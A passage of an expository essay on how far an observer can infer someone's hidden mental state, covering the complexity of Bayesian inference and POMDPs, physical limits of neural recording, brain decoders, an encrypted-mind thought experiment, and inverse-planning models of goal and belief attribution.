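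Parents need a link because, once their child is observed, learning about one parent can change the probability of the other. For example, if the annotator's mistake could have come from tiredness or from a blurred picture, learning that the picture was blurred makes it less likely that she was tired.

The standard exact algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. Fifty yes-or-no variables in groups of at most six need no more than fifty tables of 64 numbers, or 3,200 numbers, instead of 10¹⁵. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, shows that no algorithm can perform inference on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that a standard logic problem takes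 exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Particular families of these networks might still have some other feature that makes them easy. According to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022), treewidth has remained a determining factor in the complexity of exact algorithms developed since the 1980s.

Nobody knows whether a good network for a person would have a small treewidth, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. Tiredness affects patience, patience affects how an argument with a husband goes, and the argument affects that night's sleep. A network that covers many moments can therefore have a large treewidth even if each variable has only two or three parents.

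Inference also becomes easier when nothing in the network is close to certain. For each value of each variable, one can divide its highest probability by its lowest across all combinations of the parents' values. For the annotator, this ratio is 6 for making a mistake (30 per cent against 5) and 9 for being tired (90 per cent if she was tired a moment ago, 10 per cent if she was alert). Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a randomised algorithm can approximate probabilities efficiently if these ratios stay small. Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference hard, because a network needs near-certain rules to encode a logic puzzle.

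People are rarely deterministic, which is encouraging, but Kwisthout points out that the algorithm also requires a limited number of observed variables. A supervisor with a thousand labels has a thousand observed variables, and without a limit on their number, even a network whose ratios are barely above 1 can be NP-hard to approximate.

Many practical programs use methods that don't guarantee a good answer. Variational inference, for example, searches a family of simpler networks, perhaps ones with no arrows, for the one closest to the true answer. The result is often good enough.

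### When old errors fade

An observer who doesn't know a person's starting state may still end up with a good estimate. Suppose one supervisor starts out 20 per cent confident that the annotator is tired and another 80 per cent, and that her error rates are again 5 and 30 per cent. After both see her make one mistake and give eight correct labels, they are 25 and 29 per cent confident, so their starting estimates hardly matter.

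Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that this happens quickly whenever observations are informative enough. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a hidden Markov model in which someone also takes actions that can change the hidden state, as when the supervisor offers a break. Their condition, observability, compares two beliefs b and b′ with the forecasts of the next observation that follow from them:

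difference between the forecasts ≥ γ × difference between the beliefs

Each difference is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is at most 2. γ measures how informative an observation is. For the annotator, γ is the gap between her two error rates, which is 0.25. It would be 0 if the rates were equal. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of at least 0.5.

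If one observer has the right belief at some moment and another treats all S states as equally likely, the expected difference between their beliefs after t further observations is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S. With γ = 0.5, this bound falls below 0.1 after 143 observations for a thousand states and after 250 for a million. A weak signal increases the required number of observations much more than a large number of states does, because halving γ makes that number about 16 times larger. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result for a wide range of starting guesses and gives an alternative bound that depends less steeply on γ. Golowich and colleagues assume nothing about how the hidden state changes, whereas earlier proofs that the difference shrinks this quickly required the state to mix thoroughly.

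A supervisor who chooses after each label whether to offer a break faces about 10¹² possible histories after twenty labels, and the best choice may depend on the whole history. Finding a nearly optimal plan for an arbitrary POMDP is NP-hard, and probably harder still. Under observability, old observations lose their importance, so a decision-maker can ignore all but the recent ones. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that takes quasi-polynomial time, in which the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

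Observability is a demanding condition, though, because it requires at least as many possible observations as states. The annotator's answers can only be right or wrong, so the condition fails if she has a third state. Suppose that she can also be distracted, with an error rate of 17.5 per cent. All three states have different error rates, but a supervisor who thinks her equally likely to be alert or tired forecasts the same error rate as one who is certain that she is distracted. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can still take exponential time, again under the hypothesis, when the only requirement is that any two states produce different distributions of observations.

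For the fifty yes-or-no variables, each observation would need at least 10¹⁵ possible values. Even if old errors faded immediately, the observer would still have to update 10¹⁵ probabilities. The theorem is therefore most useful for coarse descriptions of a person, with perhaps a few hundred states.

Predicting what someone will do next is easier than identifying their state. Golowich and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sharan and others that, in any finite hidden Markov model, a short stretch of recent observations is enough to predict future ones nearly accurately, even without observability. If the annotator's error rate is 10 per cent in both states, her supervisor can forecast it perfectly without knowing whether she is tired.

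An observer can often improve observability by adding better sensors, even if they can't easily change how a state such as tiredness comes and goes. The most direct place to put the sensors is in or around the brain.

### What instruments can record

*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) calculates what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second, which is fast enough to separate individual spikes. A mouse has about 75 million neurons, so one bit per neuron per sample gives 7.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a second. At the same sampling rate, the roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ neurons of a human brain would produce about 10 terabytes a second. Neurons fire rarely enough that compression might reduce this by a factor of 10 or 20.

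Handling the data is easier than collecting it. A neuron's voltage signal falls by almost two-thirds every 28 micrometres, and an electrode can't distinguish it from background noise beyond about 130 micrometres. A signal ten times clearer would extend the range only to about 190 micrometres. With a 130-micrometre range, about 130,000 evenly spaced electrodes would cover a mouse's brain, but each would pick up a mix of spikes from about 800 neurons, and a computer would have to work out which neuron produced each spike.

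Marblestone and colleagues treat each electrode as a communication channel and apply Shannon's formula for the most information a noisy channel can carry. For the more distant half of those 800 neurons, the limit is about 40,000 bits a second, but reporting their spikes to the millisecond would take 400,000. Compression could reduce the requirement to about 20,000, which would just fit, but only under ideal conditions that real neurons don't meet. Marblestone and colleagues estimate a realistic maximum of about 100 neurons per electrode, whereas sorting programs in 2013 could distinguish about ten at best.

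Better programs could raise the number of neurons distinguished per electrode from ten to 100. Much beyond 100, the signals overlap so heavily that the voltage no longer contains enough information to identify which neuron fired. Recording a whole mouse brain would take about 750,000 electrodes at 100 neurons each, or 7.5 million at ten. Scaled up by number of neurons, the figures for a human brain are about 800 million and 8 billion.

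Heat and space impose further limits. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that a mouse's brain, which runs on about 15 milliwatts, could absorb about 40 milliwatts more before warming by 2 degrees Celsius, which is roughly the most warming it can tolerate for some hours. Implanted electronics that digitised every neuron's activity would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to stay within that limit. Marblestone and colleagues also assume that instruments should displace no more than 1 per cent of the brain's volume, but call this a first guess.

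Light could in principle pick out many neurons without a wire to each, but brain tissue scatters visible light within 25 to 200 micrometres. Exciting fluorescent markers throughout a brain with the usual laser methods would also overheat it in all but very short experiments. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) needs no surgery, but functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes slowly and over a wide area. If a scan divides a human brain into 2-millimetre cubes, each cube averages over roughly half a million neurons. Even with a better source of contrast, the motion of water molecules would limit MRI's detail to about 40 micrometres. A cube that wide in a mouse's cortex contains about six neurons.

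The table compares three methods with the annotator's labels. The counts are from 2013 and have risen since, but the physical constraints remain.

| Measurement | What it recovered in 2013 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with known answers | How often a person makes mistakes | Anything that does not change the error rate |
| Wired electrodes | Spikes of about 250 neurons, to less than a millisecond | All neurons farther away, and the strengths of synapses |
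| Light microscopy | Activity of about 100,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, every 1.25 seconds | The timing of individual spikes |
| Functional MRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain, about once a second | Single neurons |

The number of neurons that researchers could record at once with wired electrodes had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, electrodes would record every neuron in a mouse's brain in the 2140s and in a human brain around 2210. Marblestone and colleagues therefore consider new approaches, including ultrasound or infrared links to tiny implanted recorders, and molecules that would write a neuron's activity into a strand of DNA.

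Mark Humphries is more pessimistic in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*. He imagines a case in which explaining behaviour requires recording a large fraction of the human brain's neurons while stimulating another large fraction, and only light can do both. Scattering would probably obscure the signal, heating would change how the neurons fire, and getting light and lenses to the deeper regions would damage tissue. The argument depends on both assumptions, and the second could be wrong if one of the other methods works. Humphries still expects people to learn to predict behaviour from brain activity without completely understanding the brain.

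Spikes are also only part of the internal state. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 92,000 neurons but nearly a billion synapses, and a perfect record of one second's spikes would not reveal how strong those synapses are. If the annotator's memory of a quarrel lies in synapses that are inactive during the recording, the recording will miss it, even though the memory may determine how she answers her supervisor's next message.

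### Decoding what someone is trying to do

Most practical uses don't need the whole state. A decoder is a program that estimates one part of it from a recording, such as the word a paralysed man is trying to say, and may need only a small sample of neurons. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes monkeys that compare the strengths of two stimuli, one after the other. All the neurons in their prefrontal cortex take part in two sets of collective patterns, one for what the stimulus was and one for when it came. In the motor cortex, likewise, the same neurons take part in both preparing a movement and carrying it out.

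When many neurons carry the same information, a decoder can pool their weak signals. Suppose a woman is about to reach left or right, and each neuron's average activity differs between the two cases by only a tenth of the standard deviation of its random variation. From one neuron, a decoder can predict the direction correctly about 52 per cent of the time. If the neurons vary independently, a hundred of them raise this to 69 per cent and a thousand to 94 per cent, though the decoder still recovers nothing about why she is reaching. Neurons that share noise help less, because averaging does not remove the shared noise.

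A speech decoder typically uses activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat, so it recovers the words someone is trying to say. It usually combines this activity with a language model, which serves as the prior in Bayes' rule. Suppose a man tries to say "It was cold, so he put on his goat" as a joke, and the recorded activity is three times as likely if the word is "goat" as if it is "coat". If the language model rates "coat" 1,000 times as probable as "goat", the decoder will choose "coat" with 99.7 per cent confidence. A low error rate on ordinary sentences therefore overstates how much the decoder learned from the brain, and the decoder will tend to make its mistakes on things that only this man would say.

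Image decoders have the same weakness. They typically start from activity in the brain's visual areas, which reflects what a person is looking at, and an image generator fills in details that the recording lacks. If a woman looks at a photograph of her kitchen, the decoded picture may show a realistic kitchen with the wrong cupboards.

Even a perfect decoder would recover only the part of the state it was built to estimate. If the annotator tried to say "I'm not tired", a perfect speech decoder would output those words, but her supervisor still would not know whether they were true.

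## Whether complete physical knowledge would reveal a mental state

Suppose an observer had a complete description of someone's physical state. If mental states depend only on physical ones, that description determines what the person believes, but the observer might still be unable to work out the belief in any reasonable time. Cryptographers already know how to run a computation so that the machine's physical state determines the computation's contents, but nobody has an efficient way to find them. There is a thought experiment about whether a mind could run in the same way.

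### Computing on encrypted data

A hospital that keeps encrypted records with a cloud company must normally decrypt them before a computer can analyse them. With fully homomorphic encryption, the company's computer can analyse the records while they are still encrypted, and it produces an encrypted answer that only the hospital can read. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, the cryptographer Craig Gentry compares this to a jeweller who locks her gold in a glovebox, so that a worker can make it into a ring but can't take it. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the worker can see the gold but the company can't read the data.

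One scheme that Gentry describes uses only whole numbers. The key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 1, the hospital picks a small odd number and adds a random multiple of 101. To encrypt a 0, it does the same with a small even number. For example, 3 + 7 × 101 = 710 is an encryption of 1, and 2 + 12 × 101 = 1,214 is an encryption of 0. To decrypt a number, the hospital divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

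The company can do arithmetic on these numbers without the key. Their sum is 1,924, which leaves a remainder of 5 and so decrypts to 1, the sum of 1 and 0. Their product is 861,940, which leaves a remainder of 6 and so decrypts to 0, the product of 1 and 0. Any program can be broken into additions and multiplications of ones and zeros (with 1 + 1 counting as 0), so a computer could in principle run any program this way.

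The remainders grow with each operation and eventually make the answer wrong. If three encryptions of 1 have remainders of 3, 5 and 7, their product should decrypt to 1. But 3 × 5 × 7 is 105, which is 4 more than the key, so the product decrypts to 0. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, gives the computer an encrypted copy of the key and has it run the decryption under encryption. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a smaller remainder. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) notes that bootstrapping takes a great deal of computation. Even so, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that runs a language model with 8 billion parameters on encrypted prompts.

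Suppose an observer chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The encryption scheme is semantically secure if no polynomial-time method lets the observer guess which one with odds noticeably better than a coin toss. Each message must therefore have many encryptions, and the observer can't tell when the same data come up twice. Gentry points out that a computer working on encrypted data must also process every input, because skipping some would reveal that they didn't matter. A computer running an encrypted brain simulation would have to update the silent neurons as well as the active ones.

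This secrecy comes from a limit on computation, not on information. A wrong key nearly always turns the data into noise, so a computer with unlimited power could try every key until one produced something sensible.

### The encrypted mind

Aaronson's talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a puzzle invented by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone homomorphically encrypts a simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. The puzzle is whether it is producing your consciousness.

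In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, credits the thought experiment to Aaronson and builds a step-by-step argument on it. She assumes that every physical state comes with exactly one mental state. She is mainly interested in beliefs, such as the belief that there is a wall behind you.

Her argument requires that a digital mind be possible. If no program could behave as a person does, even allowing for random variation, physics would have to do something no computer can, which she finds doubtful. She also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with a simulation that behaves identically. If the simulation had no experience, the person's experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish while their behaviour stayed the same, and either would be strange.

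A simulation that behaves like a person may still lack mental states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates the claim that a computer could in principle reproduce the brain's relevant dynamics from the claim that doing so would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on, so one could accept the first and reject the second. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process, so running the right program can't by itself produce experience. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that the relevant computation lies in a system's causal organisation, not in an outsider's interpretation of it. It concedes that a digital simulation may not be conscious if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields.

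The argument about inference doesn't depend on consciousness, so someone who doubts that computers can be conscious can still accept it. Adele Lopez, commenting on Taylor's post, suggests replacing the mind with a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and draws simple conclusions about them. If someone encrypts the whole simulation, the computer's state still determines whether the robot has registered a wall behind it, but an observer without the key can't efficiently find out.

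The encryption also has to be secure, which nobody has proved. Gentry explains that cryptographers instead show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem they believe is hard. Modern schemes often use Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering a list of secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, the method taught in school would solve them quickly, but when they are slightly wrong, that method combines the errors until they are too large to recover the answer. Researchers generally believe that quantum computers can't solve the problem efficiently either. An efficient method exists if P = NP, but P ≠ NP would not be enough to make the encryption secure, because it is a claim about the worst cases and the encryption has to be hard to break for typical keys.

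Taylor claims that encrypting a digital mind makes no difference if the key is nearby. A company might employ a digital copy of the annotator, encrypt her while she works, and decrypt only her finished labels. Taylor would find it odd to say that the work was done without any thinking, especially if the copy had been writing papers about consciousness. Taylor compares the encryption to a virtual machine, a program that imitates one computer on another.

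Aaronson explores a view that would make this premise false, though he doesn't claim to know that the view is true. On this view, a conscious system must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into permanent, large-scale records. An ordinary digital simulation needn't do this, so it might not be conscious even before it is encrypted. If a simulation did amplify such fluctuations, they would enter the computation unencrypted and leak information about it.

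Taylor argues that moving the key away also changes nothing. If moving it one centimetre makes no difference, then repeating the move should make none, even if the key ends up a light year away. This argument is weak on its own because small changes can add up. Moving a man one centimetre further away never takes him out of earshot, but moving him a kilometre does. Taylor also gives a better argument, which is that the company could run the copy while the key was far away, then fetch the key and read the labels. If the copy had no mental life during the run, the company would have got the results of thinking even though no thinking had taken place.

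Finally, somebody destroys the distant key. Taylor argues that this can't affect the copy's mind, since nothing the copy can observe has changed. One could object that some properties depend on history. For example, whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, even if a perfect forgery has the same paper and ink. If beliefs were like this, the copy's present physical state might not determine them. Taylor acknowledges this possibility but finds it implausible that the distant past could affect a mind except through traces it has left in the present.

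Destroying a key may not destroy the information in it. The basic laws of quantum mechanics are reversible, so the light and heat from a burned key still carry its pattern. An observer who knew the state of the whole universe might be able to calculate backwards and recover the key. Taylor suggests that the heat could travel very far away or fall into a black hole. Her conclusion is therefore safer for an observer who knows everything about the computer and its surroundings than for one who knows the state of the whole universe.

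### Whether a mind needs an interpreter

Some critics would say that a computation no outsider can interpret isn't a mind. They worry that interpretation can be too easy. With a sufficiently contrived code, one could read the jiggling atoms of a rock as a game of chess, and if such readings counted, almost any object would contain every possible mind. A natural remedy is to rule out codes that supply the computation themselves, as the rock's code does by containing the whole game.

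The annotator's encrypted copy passes this test. Gentry requires that the time needed to decrypt an answer not depend on how complicated the computation was, so decrypting her label takes no longer if she thought about it for an hour. This means the thinking can't be happening during decryption. A short, fast procedure for reading her answers exists even if everyone has lost the key. If the test also required that outsiders be able to find this procedure efficiently, as a critic could insist, then whether she has beliefs would depend on how good other people are at breaking codes.

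J Bostock, another commenter on Taylor's post, wonders whether reading the encrypted mind is so hard. Encryption is a reversible map from one set of states to another, so if an observer can understand an ordinary brain by modelling its causes and effects, perhaps he can build the same model from the encrypted states. Taylor answers that if the encryption is secure, finding the right high-level description must be hard too. This seems right, because an observer trying to make sense of a brain would compare its inputs with its outputs and notice when similar states recur, and semantic security hides both.

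Another proposal is that the observer encrypt a copy of himself under the same key and run it alongside the annotator's copy. He can do this with only the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. The encrypted observer could then examine her beliefs directly. But whatever he discovered would also be encrypted, so the copy couldn't tell the original observer.

### Three readings of the result

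If all the premises hold, there is a function from physical states to mental states but no efficient way to compute it. Taylor says that in this case mind exceeds physics "epistemically", because the copy knows things about herself that an observer with complete physical knowledge can't work out efficiently. Taylor then asks whether the mental state could be computed efficiently from reality as a whole, which might include more than physics, and considers three possibilities.

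- No efficient procedure exists even given all of reality. The copy's experiences are then real but resemble mathematical facts that are hard to compute. Taylor finds this unsatisfying, because it seems to leave no place for the computation that produces them.
- Reality can compute more efficiently than physics can. Creatures in a simple simulated world might have codes that they couldn't break but that we could break from outside, and our own universe might similarly rest on something more powerful.
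- Reality contains information that physics leaves out, such as facts about high-level patterns, and the mental state follows from this information efficiently.

She doesn't settle on one but favours the last two, both of which contradict strict physicalism, the view that physics describes everything real.

Bostock finds the first possibility the most intuitive, since nothing guarantees that someone who knows a brain's physical state can efficiently compute its contents. Another commenter compares the copy's mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how the rainbow looks, and if calculating its appearance were very hard, nobody would conclude that rainbows involve something beyond physics. Taylor replies that a hard computation has to happen somewhere. But the computation that produces the copy's thoughts happens in the computer, and it takes only polynomially longer than it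 would without encryption. The hard part is reading the thoughts from outside, which the copy doesn't have to do to have them. The thought experiment therefore gives little reason to reject physicalism, but it does give good reason not to assume that whatever physics determines can be inferred efficiently.

### What this means for people

Nothing in the argument suggests that human brains are encrypted, and the success of speech and movement decoders counts against treating them as if they were. A living person also differs from the copy in an important way. Light and sound enter the body unencrypted, and speech and movement leave it unencrypted. A brain that encrypted its thoughts would have to decrypt them before they reached the muscles, so a perfect scan of the body would include the key or some mechanism that did the same job. (Knowing all of someone's beliefs might still not settle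 what they want, which is a separate problem.)

Encryption is also slow. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use it as an extreme example of a system whose internal activity looks nothing like what it computes. They suggest that this slowness may help explain why brains and artificial networks use simpler formats.

Simpler formats can still mislead. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. The answer to the easy question depended linearly on the input, while the answer to the hard one depended on it in a complicated way. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the answers, the easy question accounted for more than half of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5 per cent. By a standard measure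 of similarity, the network looked much like one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard one.

Much of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy question first. Training it on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Networks could also represent the hard question in several incompatible ways, so two networks that answered it equally well could have quite different activity.

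Nobody knows how far brains share this bias. If they do, a decoder could easily detect whether the annotator is looking at a bright picture but miss whether she trusts her supervisor, even if her trust affects her labelling more. Stimulating neurons to see what changes wouldn't necessarily reveal the omission, because researchers usually stimulate the patterns they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible. Researchers can then look for behaviour that the known signals don't explain and search the recordings again for the cause.

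## Inferring beliefs and goals from what a person does

People often work out what someone wants without recording their brain activity. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen. When he rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar, she concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. Inverse planning makes such inferences by calculation. It assumes that people choose roughly sensible ways of getting what they want, and works backwards from their actions to the beliefs and goals that would make those actions sensible.

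### Planning in reverse

The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. For each goal, the observer solves a planning problem to find out how a sensible person would pursue it. A rule that allows for mistakes, usually the Boltzmann formula, then gives the probability of each action under that goal. Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

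For example, a woman leaves her desk and comes to a junction in the corridor. The kitchen is five steps away if she turns left and seven if she turns right, while the printer is five steps to the right and seven to the left. It is nearly lunchtime, so a colleague gives the kitchen a prior probability of 80 per cent. She turns right. If each step lowers her utility by 1 and β is 1, she would turn right with probability 0.88 if she wanted the printer and 0.12 if she wanted the kitchen. The probability that she is going to the printer rises from 20 to about 65 per cent. If her colleague thinks she hardly cares about distance and sets β to 0.1, it rises only to 23 per cent.

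Beliefs complicate this. A man who drinks from a gin bottle that his wife has refilled with water may want gin and not know about the refill, or he may know about it and want water. The observer therefore has to consider beliefs and desires in pairs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, model this as a POMDP in which a person looks, updates their beliefs and then acts. For a single action, their formula is

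P(b₀, b₁, d, p, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | p, b₀) × P(p | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

The last factor is the prior over the situation s, the person's desires d and their initial beliefs b₀. From right to left, the situation determines what the person perceives (p), this perception changes their beliefs from b₀ to b₁, and the new beliefs and the person's desires lead to the action a.

### How well the method matches human observers

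In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people draw the conclusions that inverse planning predicts. Sixteen participants watched 99 animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals. The experimenters described each dot as an alien heading for one of the goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Whenever the animation paused, participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point.

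Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would mean a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings.

| What the model assumes | Judging as the alien moves | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
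| The alien may make a stop on the way to a fixed goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last model does no planning and uses only the latest move, yet it performs almost as well as the best one. In most of the animations, the latest move was about as informative as the whole path. The models differed mainly when the alien had walked round a wall that had a gap. It would have gone through the gap if it had wanted B, so participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest move fitted both equally well. The last model did not reproduce this difference. A high average correlation is weak evidence that an observer is reasoning about plans, and the few cases where the models disagree are more informative.

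The 2017 experiments also tested how people infer beliefs. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. He can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the only other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck was nowhere in the scene.

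Across 73 such scenarios, the model's correlation with participants' average judgements was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also removed parts of the model. When it assumed that the student already knew where every truck was, the correlation fell to about zero for beliefs and 0.72 for desires. When it assumed that he did not care how far he walked, the correlation was 0.10 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. A rule based only on the direction of movement did almost as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). In another experiment, participants used a man's path to infer the locations of three food carts that only he could see. The full model's correlation was again 0.91, while the movement rule reached only 0.61, even with its weights refitted for that task.

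These figures measure agreement with observers, not accuracy. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no real lunch preference, and if people systematically misread one another, a model that copied the mistake would score well. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios from the analysis because they showed behaviour that a rational student would not produce, though real people sometimes do. The method can infer goals from behaviour only by assuming a planner, since several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

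Some scenarios also provided little information about the student's beliefs. If he went straight to the Korean truck, neither the participants nor the model could infer much about what he thought was behind the building.

### Too many combinations

The maze had three possible goals. If a person can hold any combination of 20 goals, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the observer has to solve a planning problem for each. At one second per problem, interpreting one stretch of behaviour would take 12 days. With 30 goals, it would take about 34 years. Adding 20 yes-or-no beliefs to the 20 goals gives about 10¹² combinations of goals and beliefs.

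Planning can be too slow even with a short list of possible goals. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) gives the example of robot football, where a team has to anticipate its opponents' movements. The leading methods reduce how often they run a full planning program as new observations arrive, but even a few runs can take too long during a match.

A faster method might still exist, as it does for alphabetising names. Blokpoel shows that the three planning models from the maze experiments are tractable, but considers them too specific to explain how people understand one another. He proposes a more general version in which a person can pursue several goals at once, like the boy who wanted something both filling and sweet, and proves that it is intractable.

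Blokpoel, Kwisthout and others published a fuller analysis in 2013 of when goal inference is fixed-parameter tractable. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) summarises it. Inference is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows explosively only with particular features of the input, so it stays manageable for large inputs as long as those features stay small. In the table, a goal's "values" are the forms it can take. For example, the goal "what he wants to eat" might have the values sweet, salty and nothing.

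| What stays small | Does goal inference become tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of observed actions, options for each action, and number of goals | No |
| Number of observed actions, options for each action, and values of each goal | No |
| Number of goals and values of each goal | Yes |
| Ambiguity of the behaviour and values of each goal | Yes |

The third row is easy to understand, because three goals with ten values each have only 1,000 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. In the fourth row, low ambiguity means that one explanation is far more probable than the rest, so roughly speaking a search can drop poor candidates early. The first two rows are more surprising, because the inference can still be hard when the person has done only a few things and had few options each time.

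These results also leave out the computation needed for planning. The observer in the analysis already has a Bayesian network that gives the probability of each action under the relevant goals. Someone who had to work out those probabilities by solving planning problems would need additional computation.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People also reason about what others think about others, as in "Ayla thinks that Murat believes in unicorns". *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) examines how hard this reasoning is computationally. Dynamic epistemic logic describes a situation as a set of possible worlds and records which worlds each person considers possible. Events can change both the facts and what people believe about them. For example, if a manager reads an annotator's message while the annotator is out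 of the room, he knows he has read it, but she considers it possible that he hasn't.

The problem is to decide whether a statement about beliefs is true after a series of events. Van de Pol and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes all of NP, so the problem is at least as hard as any in NP.

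Van de Pol and colleagues show that limiting the number of layers of belief does not make the problem tractable. Many researchers had suspected that these layers made it intractable. People find "she thinks that he believes" harder than "he believes", and in several studies their performance dropped sharply at the fourth layer and beyond.

Uncertainty about events can make the problem grow much faster. An event that could have happened in two ways can double the number of possible worlds, so thirty such events can multiply it by about a billion. An office secret that has passed through thirty uncertain conversations may be harder to reason about than a four-layer belief about one conversation. If there are only a few events, each with only a few versions, there are few enough worlds to check directly.

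### Why people are so quick

The mother in the kitchen needed only a moment, and the brain's parallel processing does not explain her speed. Even if each of her roughly 10¹¹ neurons could test a different combination of goals at once, this would speed up the search only about as much as removing 36 goals from the list.

Cognitive scientists generally assume that human abilities must be feasible with human resources, which is called the tractable cognition thesis. Van de Pol and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. The P-cognition thesis holds that a polynomial-time method could produce every human ability. Van Rooij has objected that this rules out too much, because a problem that is hard in general may be easy on the inputs people meet. Her alternative, the FPT-cognition thesis, also allows abilities that are fixed-parameter tractable, meaning they can be computed efficiently when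 certain features of the input are small, provided those features stay small in everyday life. Both versions state a necessary condition, so a model can satisfy them and still be wrong.

If the thesis is true and P ≠ NP, people cannot be solving the general problem of goal inference. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer concludes that researchers should discard NP-hard models of the mind, including Bayesian ones. Van de Pol and colleagues prefer to keep such models, because years of experiments may support them, and look for the restriction that makes them tractable. An intractable model may describe human inference correctly in ordinary cases but wrongly imply that people could handle all other cases too.

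The second position seems better supported, because inverse planning predicted people's judgements well in both sets of experiments. That position also implies that people should fail outside the restricted cases, either by taking very long or by jumping to a wrong conclusion, as might happen when a guest tries to work out why a foreign host has suddenly gone quiet.

### Why approximation is not enough

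Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating the right conclusion can be as hard as computing it exactly. This challenges the common answer that people only approximate. Dagum and Luby proved that general probabilistic inference is hard to approximate, and Kwisthout and colleagues make the same point about finding the best explanation of a set of observations. Finding the most probable combination of hypotheses is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find a combination whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, whether that threshold is 90 per cent or 1 per cent.

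A nearly optimal explanation might also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose a neighbour sees a man climb through a window, and the evidence makes it 41 per cent likely that he has locked himself out and 40 per cent likely that he is a burglar. An approximate method could return "burglar", which is almost as probable as the best explanation, and the neighbour might then call the police on a man who may only have locked himself out.

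Approximate programs often run quickly and give good answers. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, this happens only on inputs for which the problem is tractable, such as networks of small treewidth. To explain the speed, researchers therefore have to identify the structure that makes those inputs tractable, and with that structure even exact computation may be feasible. Blokpoel adds that if people do approximate, the approximate method is the real theory of what they do, and researchers should state it and analyse its complexity.

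These proofs concern the worst case, so a method may still work well on ordinary behaviour, but calling it "approximate" does not show that it will.

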